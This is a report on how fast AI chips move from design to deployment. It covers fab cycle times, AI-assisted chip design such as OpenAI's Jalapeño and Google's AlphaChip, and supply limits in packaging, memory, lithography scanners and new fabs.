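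In its next results, on November 17, Nvidia confirmed that Rubin's main rack system "has shipped". *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) puts Rubin's first reported revenue at about $20 billion, for the quarter that ended on October 25. This was nearly twice Blackwell's revenue in its first big quarter. But Nvidia had grown so much in the meantime that it was only about 19% of the company's $107.6 billion in data center revenue, compared with about a third for Blackwell.

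As of December 2026, Rubin is in commercial use and its output is still rising. *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* (Blackwood, 2026) reports that Nvidia calls this the fastest production ramp in its history, but the company hasn't published the number of systems shipped. Rubin has not yet led Nvidia's sales in any reported quarter, and the current quarter runs until the end of January.

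Blackwell took 8 to 10 months to go from announcement to first commercial shipments, and Rubin took more than two years. Most of that difference reflects how early Nvidia announced each product, so the first silicon samples are a better starting point. Rubin's first samples existed by mid-November 2025 and commercial shipments began between late July and late October 2026, so this stage took between 8 and 11 months. If the samples needed at least 15 weeks, as in the table, Nvidia must have taped out the chip by about early August 2025. That gives a production lead time of at least a year, close to the high case without a respin. If Nvidia paid the foundry to rush the samples, the tape-out might have been somewhat later.

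### How short wafer processing could be

Wafers spend most of their time in a fab waiting. A scanner, the machine that exposes the pattern, may need only a minute for each wafer, but wafers travel in lots, usually of 25, and each has to wait for all the others. Leachman points out that a lot can take 45 minutes from when the scanner starts on it until a robot takes it away. The lot then queues for the next machine, and it does this hundreds of times.

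Engineers call the total time from start to finish the cycle time. A rule from queueing theory, Little's law, connects it with the number of wafers in the fab:

work in progress = output rate × cycle time

Semiconductor Engineering gives the example of a fab that contains 12,000 unfinished lots and completes 4,000 a month, so its cycle time is three months. If the fab could keep completing 4,000 lots a month with only 6,000 unfinished, the cycle time would fall to a month and a half. Customers would receive a new design sooner, but the fab would produce no more chips per month than before.

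The difficulty is that the waiting lots help to keep expensive machines busy. Machines break down and lots arrive unevenly, so a machine with no queue in front of it will often stand idle. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, where both arrivals and processing times vary randomly, the average time a lot spends at a machine is

time at the machine = processing time ÷ (1 − utilization)

where utilization is the share of the time that the machine is working. If processing takes an hour, a lot spends 2 hours at a machine that is busy 50% of the time, 5 hours at 80%, and 10 hours at 90%. Real fabs schedule their work and do better than this, but the same thing happens to them: waiting times rise steeply as the machines approach full use. Michael Lercel of ASML told Semiconductor Engineering that a fab with very low utilization could run at close to the bare processing time.

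In this model, a fab that reduced its utilization from 90% to 80% would halve its cycle time and lose 11% of its output. For a new AI chip, that could save six to nine weeks on each pass through the fab. But each new design would gain that time only once, while the fab would lose output for as long as it ran at the lower utilization. Because customers are already waiting for AI chips, a foundry has little reason to run its whole fab this way.

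A fab can process a few wafers faster by making them priority lots, or hot lots, which go to the front of every queue. It may even keep a machine free for them. All the other lots then wait a little longer, so this works only while there are few priority lots. Priority lots therefore suit samples and respins, which need few wafers, but can do little to speed up volume production.

Rapidus, a new Japanese foundry, is trying to shorten the cycle time for ordinary lots as well. Most fabs process wafers in batches at some steps, such as in furnaces, and wafers have to wait until there are enough to fill the machine. Rapidus processes wafers one at a time at every step. Van Gerven reports that it promises a cycle time of 50 days for 2-nanometer chips, instead of the usual 120, and 15 days for priority lots. On a chip with 80 layers, 50 days would be about 0.6 days per layer, compared with 0.8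 at the best fabs in Leachman's 2017 estimate.

The evidence for these targets is still thin. Slides by Ishimaru, of Rapidus, show cycle time falling by up to 60% in simulation when a fab combines single-wafer processing with 13-wafer lots. The simulation comes from a 2000 conference paper by A. Koike, apparently the same Atsuyoshi Koike who now runs the company. Rapidus also obtained working test transistors 12 days after the first lot entered its fab, according to Converge Digest (2025). But the fab was nearly empty at the time, and a test transistor needs much less wiring than a complete processor. Rapidus will not have to keep its cycle time short in a full fab until mass production, which it plans to begin in 2027.

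Single-wafer processing also has drawbacks. Tom's Hardware notes that some of the machines process fewer wafers per hour than batch machines, that the equipment is more complex and expensive, and that moving every wafer separately takes extra coordination. If the slower machines become bottlenecks, the method could lengthen the cycle time. Its other advantage, which may be more important, is that engineers can measure each wafer and adjust the settings before processing the next one, instead of discovering a fault after a whole batch has gone through. Futurum Group reports that Rapidus hopes this will cut the time from tape-out to a commercial yield from about a year to between three and six months.

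By 2017, lithography scanners that once handled 100 wafers an hour could handle 275, but cycle times had kept rising because each new generation of chips needed more steps. Extreme ultraviolet lithography removed some of those steps, and ASML, which sells the machines, expected it to shorten cycle times by at least a month at 7 nanometers.

Even without any queues, the fab has to build each layer on top of the last. Heating, deposition and etching all take time, and running them too fast can damage the chip. An advanced chip may need 1,000 steps. At Rapidus's target of 15 days for a priority lot, each step would average 22 minutes, including the move to the next machine. That leaves little waiting to remove, so two weeks is probably close to the minimum for a complete leading-edge wafer unless engineers find ways to make chips in fewer steps.

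If Rapidus met both its targets, sample wafers would take about 2 weeks and production wafers about 7, reducing the low case in the table from 33 weeks to 20. The fab would then account for less than half of the production lead time. The other 11 weeks would go to masks, packaging, testing and debugging, which faster wafer processing would not shorten.

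## How far AI has sped up chip design

AI can help chip designers finish a design faster, so that the chip reaches the factory sooner, or improve the design, so that the same number of wafers provides more computing power.

Finishing a chip design sooner and making the chip more powerful have different effects on deployed compute. Suppose a company makes 100,000 TPUv7s a quarter, each equivalent to 2.3 H100s, and is designing a successor equivalent to 4.6. If AI lets it finish the successor three months early, one quarter's production switches from the old chip to the new one, which adds 230,000 H100-equivalents. The gain is limited to that quarter because the company would have been making the successor afterward anyway. If AI instead makes the successor 10% more powerful but no earlier, it adds 46,000 H100-equivalents in every quarter of production, so the total gain matches that of the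 earlier finish after five quarters. AI can do both in one project, and a company that saved three months on every generation would get the gain from finishing early each time.

### Single design tasks

The clearest evidence comes from single tasks, because engineers can compare the same task with and without AI, and Nvidia has published several such comparisons. For each new manufacturing process, engineers redraw thousands of standard cells, the small ready-made circuits, such as logic gates, that are repeated across a chip. Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, said in a 2022 talk that this used to take about ten people most of a year. Nvidia's AI tool NVCell could do 92% of the cells in a few days on a few GPUs. Another Nvidia tool, a neural network, predicts where the voltage will sag inside a chip. It took three seconds, or 18 minutes including the preparation of its input, compared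 with three hours for a conventional program, and was about 94% accurate.

Nvidia has also used AI to improve circuits. Its PrefixRL system designed addition circuits up to 25% smaller than equally fast ones from a commercial tool, and its H100 chip contains nearly 13,000 AI-designed circuits.

These savings are hard to convert into calendar months. NVCell saves a great deal of labor, but it brings tape-out forward only if other engineers were waiting for the cells. Dally did not say how much sooner any chip had taped out.

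Google's AlphaChip decides where each part of a circuit should go, a task called placement. Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues described the method in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (2021). A neural network places the large components, mostly blocks of memory, one at a time on a grid. Conventional software then fits the much smaller standard cells around them. The system scores the layout on estimated wire length, wire crowding and how tightly the cells are packed, then uses the score to adjust the network. After training on earlier chip blocks, the network can place a new one in under six hours, whereas engineers could take months. Sequoia Capital's *How Ricursive Intelligence’s Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future*, an interview with two of AlphaChip's creators by an investor in their new company, mentions curved and donut-shaped placements that human designers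 would not attempt.

Google DeepMind reported in 2024 that AlphaChip had placed 10 blocks of the TPU v5e, 15 of the v5p and 25 of Trillium, the sixth-generation TPU. AlphaChip shortened the wires by 3.2% on the v5e and 6.2% on Trillium, compared with layouts by Google's engineers. Google later said it had also used AlphaChip for Ironwood, the TPUv7.

Other researchers have disputed how well the method works. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues rebuilt it for *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023) and found that an older search technique and a commercial tool often produced better layouts. Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher at the software company Synopsys, argued in 2024 that the original paper left out data outsiders needed to check it, and that AlphaChip had benefited from a commercial tool's initial placement. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean replied in *That Chip Has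 Sailed* (2024) that the rebuilt version was not first trained on earlier blocks and used far less computing power. They also said that the initial placement made no significant difference and that Synopsys sells competing software. The journal *Nature* attached a warning to the original paper in 2023, then published an addendum in 2024 and let the paper stand.

The objection about practice is serious because the method is meant to learn from earlier blocks. But Google's TPU blocks are secret, so nobody outside the company can repeat the comparison on them. Google's continued use of AlphaChip suggests its engineers find it useful. Even by Google's figures, the gain is a 6% reduction in wire length on some blocks. Google has not said how much faster that makes a whole TPU or how much earlier the TPU arrived.

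### Jalapeño

The best-known evidence about a whole chip comes from Jalapeño, which OpenAI designed with Broadcom to run trained AI models (inference). OpenAI (2026) said in its June announcement that the chip had gone from initial design to tape-out in nine months, which it believed was the fastest development cycle ever for a high-performance chip of this kind. The announcement's summary says "from design to production", but OpenAI only had samples in its laboratory at the time. Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* describes even 18 to 24 months from concept to tape-out as fast for a leading AI chip.

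The nine months and the 18 to 24 months start at different points. At the Hot Chips conference in August, OpenAI's engineers counted the nine months from the first version of the code that describes the chip's logic. According to ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), their timeline put the architectural concept in late 2024 and tape-out about a year later, in late 2025. In *OpenAI Jalapeño*, Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) count from the middle of 2024, when OpenAI began hiring the team, and get about 16 months. In *Inside OpenAI’s First Chip*, an interview with OpenAI's head of hardware, Richard Ho, Lorica (2026) mentions hearing 19 months. The joint work began before the nine months did, since OpenAI and its partners already hoped by October 2024 to have a first custom chip by 2026, according to Fortune (2024).

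Jalapeño took about 12 months to go from concept to tape-out, instead of 18 to 24. Saving 6 to 12 months is impressive, particularly for a company's first chip.

Shan and colleagues date the tape-out of Jalapeño's full package, including the memory as well as the processor die, to November 2025. They date the same milestone for Nvidia's Rubin to October 2025, but Nvidia had working Rubin silicon by mid-November, far too soon for wafers started in October. Rubin's processor dies were therefore probably in the fab before the package was final, and Jalapeño's die may also have gone to the fab somewhat before November.

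### What AI contributed to Jalapeño

OpenAI's most detailed account, *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), credits AI with exploring possible implementations, speeding up the cycle of designing, measuring and checking, and improving the arithmetic circuits. Ho described some of this work at an industry event that Futurum Group covered. OpenAI's engineers start hundreds of AI agents that work overnight, checking the logic, shrinking circuits, and adjusting the layout until every signal arrives on time. The agents read the design software's logs, work out what went wrong, and change the settings for the next attempt.

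Shan and colleagues report that AI also reduced the area of the matrix engines by 10% and that of another group of arithmetic units by 8%. These savings apply only to parts of the chip. If the matrix engines filled a third of the processor, a 10% reduction would free about 3% of its area. ServeTheHome also reports a 56% improvement to one multiplication circuit, but doesn't specify whether this was in area, power or speed.

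In Briefly's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations*, OpenAI's president says that the models started with components human engineers had already optimized, and found further improvements that would have taken those engineers weeks. *Behind OpenAI's 9-Month Chip* (2026) therefore warns against concluding that AI can now design chips by itself. But All About Circuits reports that Brockman told CNBC the overall effect on the schedule was "very surprising to us".

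Saving weeks on circuits would not explain a reduction of 6 to 12 months. The agents that checked the design may account for more of it, since checking takes much of a normal schedule, but OpenAI has not published a breakdown. Broadcom also helped a good deal. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* says that Broadcom reuses much of its logic from one customer's chip to the next. Broadcom had also spent a decade developing packaging methods, partly for Google's TPUs. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) reports that OpenAI did the core design while Broadcom supplied expertise in connectivity and other areas. Shan and colleagues are convinced that AI sped up the work, but they also mention heavy spending, pragmatic design decisions and a very good team.

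Nobody designed the same chip without AI for comparison, so any estimate of how much time AI saved is a guess. It probably saved the team more than a few weeks but much less than the whole 6 to 12 months. The usual schedule already reflects some use of AI, since Synopsys and its competitor Cadence had been selling AI optimization tools for several years. Futurum Group suggests watching whether OpenAI's second chip arrives faster than its first. That will be a better test of current AI, because the team had to design Jalapeño with models from 2025 or earlier.

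### Jalapeño's performance and deployment

In OpenAI's August tests on three publicly available models, the Jalapeño chip did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt at peak throughput as Nvidia's Blackwell systems, and took about 28% to 59% as long to complete requests. OpenAI calculated work per watt from each chip's rated power, which is 700 watts for Jalapeño and 1,200 or 1,400 watts for the Blackwell chips.

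Shan and colleagues watched some of the tests in OpenAI's laboratory and confirmed the results, but OpenAI supplied the numbers. The tests used short, single exchanges, which are easier than the long tasks AI agents perform. Blackwell is also an easier comparison than Rubin, which Jalapeño will compete with. Against the best public Rubin results, Shan and colleagues found that Jalapeño produced more text per unit of electricity and about the same amount per dollar. Jalapeño may improve further because, unlike the Rubin results, its results did not use speculative decoding, a technique in which a small model drafts several words for the large one to check at once. Part of Jalapeño's cost advantage comes from Broadcom taking a smaller profit margin than Nvidia, rather than from the chip's design.

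Jalapeño looks much weaker when measured in H100-equivalents. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) gives its peak 8-bit speed as 3.4 quadrillion operations per second. An H100's is about 2 quadrillion, so Jalapeño counts as roughly 1.7 H100s, less than a TPUv7. The unit doesn't account for Jalapeño's strengths, which are moving data to and from memory and 4-bit arithmetic, where it is about four times as fast as in 8-bit.

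In August, OpenAI planned to begin deploying its Jalapeño chip by the end of 2026, but as of early December it does not appear to have confirmed that deployment has started. Even if it has, Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reports that the company expected only a limited number of systems this year. Hsiao's *Broadcom says five AI chip partners are ramping, OpenAI slated for 2027* reported in March that volume use would begin in 2027. Shan and colleagues expect most of the 2027 output to come near the end of that year.

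A revised version of the chip, with about 25% better performance per watt, was already in the fab when OpenAI presented its results in August. At the speeds given for wafer processing and packaging, samples should be ready by early February 2027 at the latest. This slightly complicates the nine-month figure, because a team can reach tape-out sooner by leaving some improvements for a second version, but it then has to do that work after tape-out.

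Shan and colleagues say OpenAI's next goal is 100 megawatts of Jalapeño systems. They estimate that 128 chips and their host computers draw about 160 kilowatts, so 100 megawatts would run at most 80,000 chips. Those would amount to about 136,000 H100-equivalents, less than 1% of the 16 million in operation at the end of 2025. The chips will also do little for training new models, for which OpenAI still depends on Nvidia and others.

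### Agents that design whole processors

In 2026 AI agents also began to take small designs from a written specification to a finished layout. The startup Verkor gave its agent, Design Conductor, a 219-word description of a simple 32-bit processor. Within 12 hours, and without human help, the agent had written the logic, tested it and produced a layout that should run at 1.48 GHz. Verkor compared the processor's performance to that of a low-end Intel laptop chip from 2011.

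No fab has made this processor, and none could from the existing layout, because Verkor used a process design kit that academics created for research and that doesn't match any factory's process. Engineers would first have to adapt the design to a real process. In 2023, researchers at New York University sent a chip for manufacture after designing it in conversation with GPT-4, but it was an 8-bit processor on an old 130-nanometer process, and a human engineer guided the conversation.

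Both designs are far smaller than an H100, which has 80 billion transistors. Much of the difficulty of designing a large chip comes from the interactions between its parts, so success with one small processor is weak evidence of how soon agents could design an AI chip on their own. Current models are considerably stronger than the ones Verkor used, and someone may well have tried a larger design since.

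### What a shorter design time can save

A chip's total development time is the sum of its design time, D, and the time from tape-out to deployment, P:

total time = D + P

If AI makes design s times faster, the total becomes D/s + P, and the whole process speeds up by a factor of

(D + P) ÷ (D/s + P)

This factor can't exceed (D + P) ÷ P, however large s becomes. Computer engineers know this limit as Amdahl's law, which describes how much a program can speed up when only part of it runs faster.

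For Jalapeño, P is about 13 months, counting from the November 2025 tape-out to the end of 2026, when OpenAI plans to start deployment. It is about 24 months counting to late 2027, when Shan and colleagues expect most of the output. The table combines both values of P with different design times.

| Design time (months) | Total to first deployment (months) | Total to large volume (months) |
|---|---|---|
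| 24 | 37 | 48 |
| 18 | 31 | 42 |
| 12 (Jalapeño, from concept) | 25 | 36 |
| 9 (Jalapeño, from first logic code) | 22 | 33 |
| 0 | 13 | 24 |

Suppose a chip normally takes 18 months to design and another 13 months to reach first deployment. Doubling the speed of design would cut the total from 31 months to 22, making the whole process 1.4 times as fast. Designing the chip ten times as fast would make the whole process 2.1 times as fast, and eliminating design time entirely would make it 2.4 times as fast.

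If an AI had done all nine months of Jalapeño's detailed design in one afternoon in February 2025, deployment could have started in about March 2026 instead of at the end of that year. Large volumes would have arrived in early 2027. Saving nine months would have helped OpenAI's business a great deal, but the remaining delay would have been longer than nine months.

AI can also shorten P a little. OpenAI's models helped engineers get the first samples working, and better checking before tape-out could prevent a respin. A full respin can add 25 weeks, or nearly six months, by the estimates for the stages after tape-out. Avoiding one would save about as much time as cutting the design from 15 months to 9. Because so few chips are ready for production at the first attempt, spending the time AI saves on more testing might sometimes be better than taping out sooner.

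### More frequent generations

The arithmetic so far covers a single chip, but companies start designing the next generation while the fab is still making the current one. The interval between generations can therefore be much shorter than D + P, and for a single team it depends mainly on D.

The best argument that faster design matters more than the table suggests is that its gains compound. In three years, a team that needs 18 months for each design can tape out two chips, while a team that needs nine months can tape out four. If every generation were 40% better than the last, the slower team's chips would improve 2.0-fold and the faster team's 3.8-fold. Each design would still take 13 months or more to reach a data center, but after that initial wait customers would get bigger improvements every year.

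However, the faster team would probably not keep up a 40% improvement per generation. Part of each generation's improvement usually comes from a new manufacturing process or better memory, and these arrive on their own schedules. TSMC introduces a new process only every two or three years, so some of the extra chips would have to improve through design alone. Each generation also needs its own masks, debugging and customer tests.

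OpenAI seems to be moving toward overlapping chip generations. By August 2026, before it had deployed any Jalapeño chips, it said its second generation was deep in development and a third was taking shape. Google introduced four new TPU systems in a year, but companies can also develop several products at once by employing several design teams, so the number of products does not measure how much AI contributed.

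Faster design also lets engineers fit a chip to newer models. When OpenAI announced its partnership with Broadcom, Brockman said that designing its own chip would let the company apply what it had learned from its models to the hardware. That knowledge becomes outdated while the chip is in development. If design takes 24 months and production takes 13, a chip reaches its first users about three years after the designers choose its basic architecture. Cutting design to nine months reduces that gap to under two years. AI can shorten the gap further by making late changes safer. According to ServeTheHome, OpenAI's team was still making major changes to Jalapeño on the day it froze the chip's logic.

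Faster design is worth more for specialized chips than for general ones. Shan and colleagues explain that the balance between reading a user's input and generating output has shifted considerably as models have learned to reason and act as agents. OpenAI responded by making one general chip for both jobs instead of a separate chip for each. A general chip is less likely to become outdated, so its designers gain less from using the latest information. For a chip like Google's reported Frozen v2, with part of a model's architecture built in, a few months could determine whether it is useful at all.

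Each new chip generation also requires programmers to rewrite the kernels. AI has reduced this work more clearly than it has reduced design time. OpenAI's engineers used AI to get three models outside the original plan running well on Jalapeño within two months. On selected parts of one model, the AI's code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as code by human experts. Shan and colleagues saw throughput more than double at some settings in less than two weeks. Gains like these make it easier for a company to change its hardware often.

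### Estimates from interviews

The only estimates for AI systems far better than today's are expert guesses. Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025) reports guesses from people interviewed for a separate report on chip design. They expected that a specialized chip-design AI that thinks 100 times as fast as human designers would raise the computing power available per dollar by 1.5 to 4 times within a year. A "perfect" GPU design might raise it by 10 to 100 times or more.

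Forethought estimates from these figures that the fast designer would make hardware progress 2 to 4 times as fast as usual. A perfect design that arrived over two years would make it 4 to 14 times as fast.

This is weak evidence. Forethought calls the work a rough research note and says it is less confident than usual in the methods and conclusions. Forethought doesn't say in the note who the interviewees were, how many there were, or whether they gave the ranges themselves, so readers can't tell whether "1.5 to 4 times" reflects a disagreement between two people or the uncertainty of a dozen.

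The conversions are also hard to reproduce because they imply different rates of normal growth in computing power per dollar. If a 1.5-fold improvement in a year is twice the usual pace, normal growth is about 22% a year. If a fourfold improvement is four times the usual pace, normal growth is about 41%. The top of the range for a perfect design, a 100-fold improvement over two years at 14 times the usual pace, implies only 18%. Forethought may have rounded heavily or used different assumptions for each figure, but the multipliers shouldn't be used in a forecast as they stand.

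The two estimates are also of different things. The estimate of 10 to 100 times for a perfect design is a guess about how much room for improvement is left, not about whether anyone will find such a design in two years. The estimate for the fast designer is about speed, but thinking is only part of a designer's work. Engineers also wait for simulations and layout software to run, which is why OpenAI leaves its agents working overnight. An AI that thought 100 times as fast would still wait for these programs unless it could also speed them up or run them less often.

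OpenAI's Jalapeño chip gives a rough check on the lower estimate. OpenAI used AI throughout its design, and the chip was about level with Nvidia's Rubin in work per dollar before further software improvements. Nvidia also uses AI in chip design and has far more experience, so the comparison doesn't test AI against unaided humans. The models of 2025 were also nothing like the designer in the interviews. But Jalapeño gives no sign yet of a jump as large as fourfold.

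Even if the interviewees were right about the design, Forethought expects that companies would need many more months to build up a stock of the new chips.

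## Which chip improvements need new factories, machines or power

Some AI-designed improvements need only new masks, while others need new machines or new factories. The table sorts chip improvements by how much physical change they require, starting with the least.

| What has to change | Example | Current wait |
|---|---|---|
| Masks on an existing production line | A smaller arithmetic circuit for a TPU | 8 to 19 months from tape-out to delivery, plus any queue for a slot |
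| Packaging or memory | Packages built on large rectangular panels | About two years from pilot line to production |
| The manufacturing process in an existing fab | A switch from 5-nanometer to 3-nanometer chips | About two years for a major upgrade, or five to seven for a process that is still to be developed |
| Lithography machines | Scanners that print finer features | Probably 2029 or later for a new order, and 2030 for TSMC's first use of the newest type |
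| The fab | TSMC's next 3-nanometer fab in Tainan, Taiwan | Two to three years to build, then one to two to ramp |
| The factories that make the machines | ASML's second campus in Eindhoven | Probably no extra machines before 2028, and chips later still |

Some of these waits overlap, since a company can build a fab while it develops the process that the fab will run. The waits also don't always get longer from one row to the next. For example, a new foundry might finish its building before it can get the lithography machines.

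### More computing power from the same wafers

When only the masks change, the foundry can use its existing building, machines and process. The circuit that AlphaEvolve proposed for Google's TPU was a change of this kind. But a chip's designer might currently have to wait for production capacity. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported in September that TSMC was short of both 3-nanometer and 2-nanometer capacity, and that Nvidia and Apple still had the largest share. Customers' shares can change, though. Amazon's chip-design unit got more 3-nanometer capacity after increasing its tape-outs.

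A better design can raise the total even when a fab is full, because

computing power produced = wafers × working chips per wafer × computing power per chip

A better design can get more chips from each wafer, or more computing power from each chip, without more wafers or new machines. Suppose a foundry gives a chip company 10,000 wafers a month, and each wafer yields 50 working chips, each equivalent to two H100s. The company then gets 1 million H100-equivalents a month. If AI shrinks the chip's area by 10%, each wafer holds about 11% more chips, and output rises to 1.11 million. The designer could instead keep the chip at its old size and fill the spare area with more arithmetic circuits, which would give the same number of chips, each with up to 11% more computing power.

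### When packaging or memory is the limit

These two ways of using the spare area are worth the same only if wafers are the scarce input. An AI chip also needs advanced packaging and HBM. For a chip with one processor die,

finished chips = the smallest of: working dies; packages the plant can assemble; HBM stacks ÷ stacks per chip

Suppose a company can get 1.2 million dies, 1 million packages and 5.4 million HBM stacks in one quarter, and each chip needs one die, one package and six stacks. It can finish only 900,000 chips before it runs out of memory. Shrinking the die would increase the supply of dies but not the number of finished chips. Making each die more powerful would still help if the memory could deliver data fast enough for the extra circuits. If a new design needed only five stacks per chip, there would be enough memory for 1.08 million chips, and output would rise to 1 million,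 the most that packaging allows.

In March 2026 Epoch AI estimated which of these inputs had been scarce in 2025 by comparing the world's supply of each with the amount that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used. It estimated the supply of processor wafers at 3.2 to 3.5 million. To get this figure, it divided TSMC's revenue from its 3- to 5-nanometer processes by estimated wafer prices, then adjusted for other foundries, which had about 10% of the market. It estimated the supply of HBM at about $31.6 billion over the relevant months, based on the memory maker Micron's estimates of the market. For packaging, it estimated a supply of 580,000 to 625,000 wafers from analysts' figures for TSMC's CoWoS capacity.

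The researchers estimated what the four companies used by starting from chip sales and working back through each chip's die size, memory and yield. They also allowed for fabs making the dies about 16 weeks before a chip ships, and for packaging happening about 8 weeks before. A simulation then drew each uncertain number from a range of plausible values.

The four companies used more than 90% of the CoWoS capacity and HBM but only about 12% of the advanced processor wafers. Epoch AI concluded that packaging and memory were the main limits on AI chip production that year.

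A high share alone does not prove a shortage. AI chips are the main use for HBM, so their designers would buy most of it even if there were plenty. The low share of processor wafers is better evidence. Most of those wafers went into phones, computers and other products, and AI companies could probably have outbid some of those customers if they could have packaged more dies. Epoch AI inferred chip sales from revenue and estimated many of the technical figures, but only an error of more than sevenfold would turn 12% into 90%.

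By late 2026 processor wafers were scarce as well. According to StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, a summary of TSMC's January call with investors, the company's managers already considered its wafer supply the main bottleneck for AI. On the July call (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026), Wei said packaging capacity was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". He welcomed competing packaging technology because it would let TSMC sell more wafers. Chen's September report also listed CoWoS packaging as in short supply.

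Memory is probably still a limit too. Epoch AI estimated that HBM rose from 52% to 63% of spending on AI chip components between early 2024 and late 2025, though part of the rise may reflect more memory per chip. In July Wei joked that he was jealous of the memory industry's 86% gross margins. Margins that high suggest that customers can't easily get memory elsewhere.

One reason for the change since 2025 is that AI chips increasingly use the 3-nanometer process, which already had many other customers. In the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei listed phones, cars and the base dies of HBM stacks among the process's uses. Making more of this memory can therefore require more 3-nanometer wafers. TSMC also has less phone production left for AI chips to displace. High-performance computing, which includes AI chips, grew from 61% of TSMC's revenue in the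 first quarter of 2026 to 68% in the third, while smartphones fell from 26% to 21%.

With silicon, packaging and memory all in short supply, the most useful design improvement is one that makes each chip more powerful without using more of any of them. Making the die smaller helps less, because the extra dies would still need packages and high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

Packaging capacity can grow faster than fab capacity. TSMC's CoWoS output rose nearly fivefold in two years, from 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025, according to analysts' figures used by Epoch AI. But packages are also getting larger. *台积电法说会*, 张's Chinese report and transcript of TSMC's October call, quotes Wei as saying that the company now mass-produces packages five times as large as the biggest area a scanner can print in one exposure. It is developing versions 9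 and 14 times that area. A 300-millimeter wafer has room for at most 16 packages of the current size and five of the largest, before allowing for waste at the edge.

Rectangular panels would waste less space than round wafers. TSMC is building a pilot line for a panel-based method called CoPoS, and in April Wei said he expected production "a couple of years later". A chip design that depends on CoPoS would therefore have to wait until about 2028, no matter how quickly AI finished it.

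### A new process in an existing fab

A foundry can also change the process that a fab runs. TSMC is converting some of its 5-nanometer machines in Tainan to make 3-nanometer chips, and Evertiq's *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan* (2026) links the move to growing demand. TSMC has not said how long each conversion takes, but Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* allows two years for a significant fab upgrade. Conversion reduces capacity for chips that use the 5-nanometer process, including Blackwell, so the net gain in AI chips is smaller than the number of new 3-nanometer wafers suggests.

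The wait is much longer if engineers still have to develop the process. Wei said in July that it now takes five to seven years to develop a process like TSMC's A14, build the capacity and ramp up production. TSMC plans trial production of A14 in 2027 and volume production in 2028. A14 chips should run 10% to 15% faster than 2-nanometer chips at the same power, or use 25% to 30% less power at the same speed, and fit almost 20% more circuitry into the same area.

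A year later TSMC plans to offer A13, a version of A14 with every dimension 3% smaller, so a chip takes up about 6% less area. TSMC has kept the design rules compatible, which should make it easier for customers to move an A14 chip to A13. An AI that found a refinement like this could help many existing designs at once, but customers would still need new masks and the foundry would have to test the change.

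TSMC's 2-nanometer process shows how slowly a new process reaches a large share of output. It entered volume production in the last quarter of 2025 but contributed almost nothing to the company's wafer revenue in the next quarter. Its share rose to 3% in the second quarter of 2026 and 8% in the third. TSMC calls this a steep ramp and expects to more than double 2-nanometer capacity in 2027.

### Lithography machines and the factories that make them

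Leading-edge fabs need ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in October that planned supply for 2027 and 2028 would not fully meet demand, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026). Some customers want to order machines for 2029 and even 2030. Fouquet gave no delivery time for a single machine, but a buyer who has not reserved one would probably wait at least two years.

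Gore-Langton (2026), in *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*, reports that ASML had planned to raise capacity by 30% in 2027 and possibly another 30% in 2028, which would total 69%. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the AI computing power companies sell each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. It can grow faster than the supply of ASML's scanners because newer chips provide more computing power per wafer and because AI has taken capacity from other products, which it can't keep doing indefinitely.

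The equipment shortage affects some foundries more than others. TSMC told investors in July that it expected no bottlenecks in its expansion because it plans with equipment makers well in advance. In October it acknowledged that equipment was in short supply but kept its spending plans. New foundries that lack such arrangements with equipment makers are likely to wait longer.

A better kind of scanner takes even longer to affect chip production. ASML's newest scanners, called High-NA EUV, collect light over a wider angle and can print finer features. ASML shipped the first one to Intel at the end of 2023, but TSMC plans to start using them only in 2030, when Wei expects the technology to be mature and cheap enough for volume production. Part of that delay is TSMC's choice. But if an AI found a better optical system, ASML would still have to build and test it before foundries could begin to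 adapt their processes. Better control software can reach production sooner because ASML can install it on scanners already in fabs.

Making many more scanners requires more factory space. ASML began building its second large campus in Eindhoven on September 8, 2026, and Fouquet is looking for ways to add capacity "especially in 2028 and beyond". Suppliers such as Zeiss, which makes the mirrors, would have to expand too. Chipmakers would then have to install the extra scanners in fabs, so chips made with them may not arrive in large numbers before the end of the decade.

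### New fabs and attempts to build them faster

Wei said in April that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up, for a total of three to five years. TSMC's recent projects suggest that the time varies widely by place. Liu reports in *TSMC to Add a New 3nm Fab as AI Orders Pile up* that the company announced another 3-nanometer fab in Tainan in October, with production to start in the first half of 2028, only 15 to 20 months after the announcement. TSMC already has a large group of fabs there and may have prepared the site before the announcement. The 2028 date is also for the start of volume production rather than full output.

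TSMC announced its second Arizona fab in December 2022 and expects volume production in the third quarter of 2027, almost five years later. It changed the schedule along the way, so this is not a reliable measure of how fast fabs can be built in the United States. TSMC had finished the building by April 2026, so installing the machines and preparing them for production will take about 15 months or more, a wait that would remain even if robots could put up the building overnight.

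TSMC is trying to build faster, but so far it is running more projects at once rather than finishing each one much sooner. During 2026 it raised its planned investment for the year from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion. It plans 13 leading-edge and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next several years, and five or six more abroad. The second Arizona fab has moved from "the second half" of 2027 to the third quarter, a gain of three months at most. The Tainan fab due in the first half of 2027 and the Japanese fab due in 2028 are on schedule.

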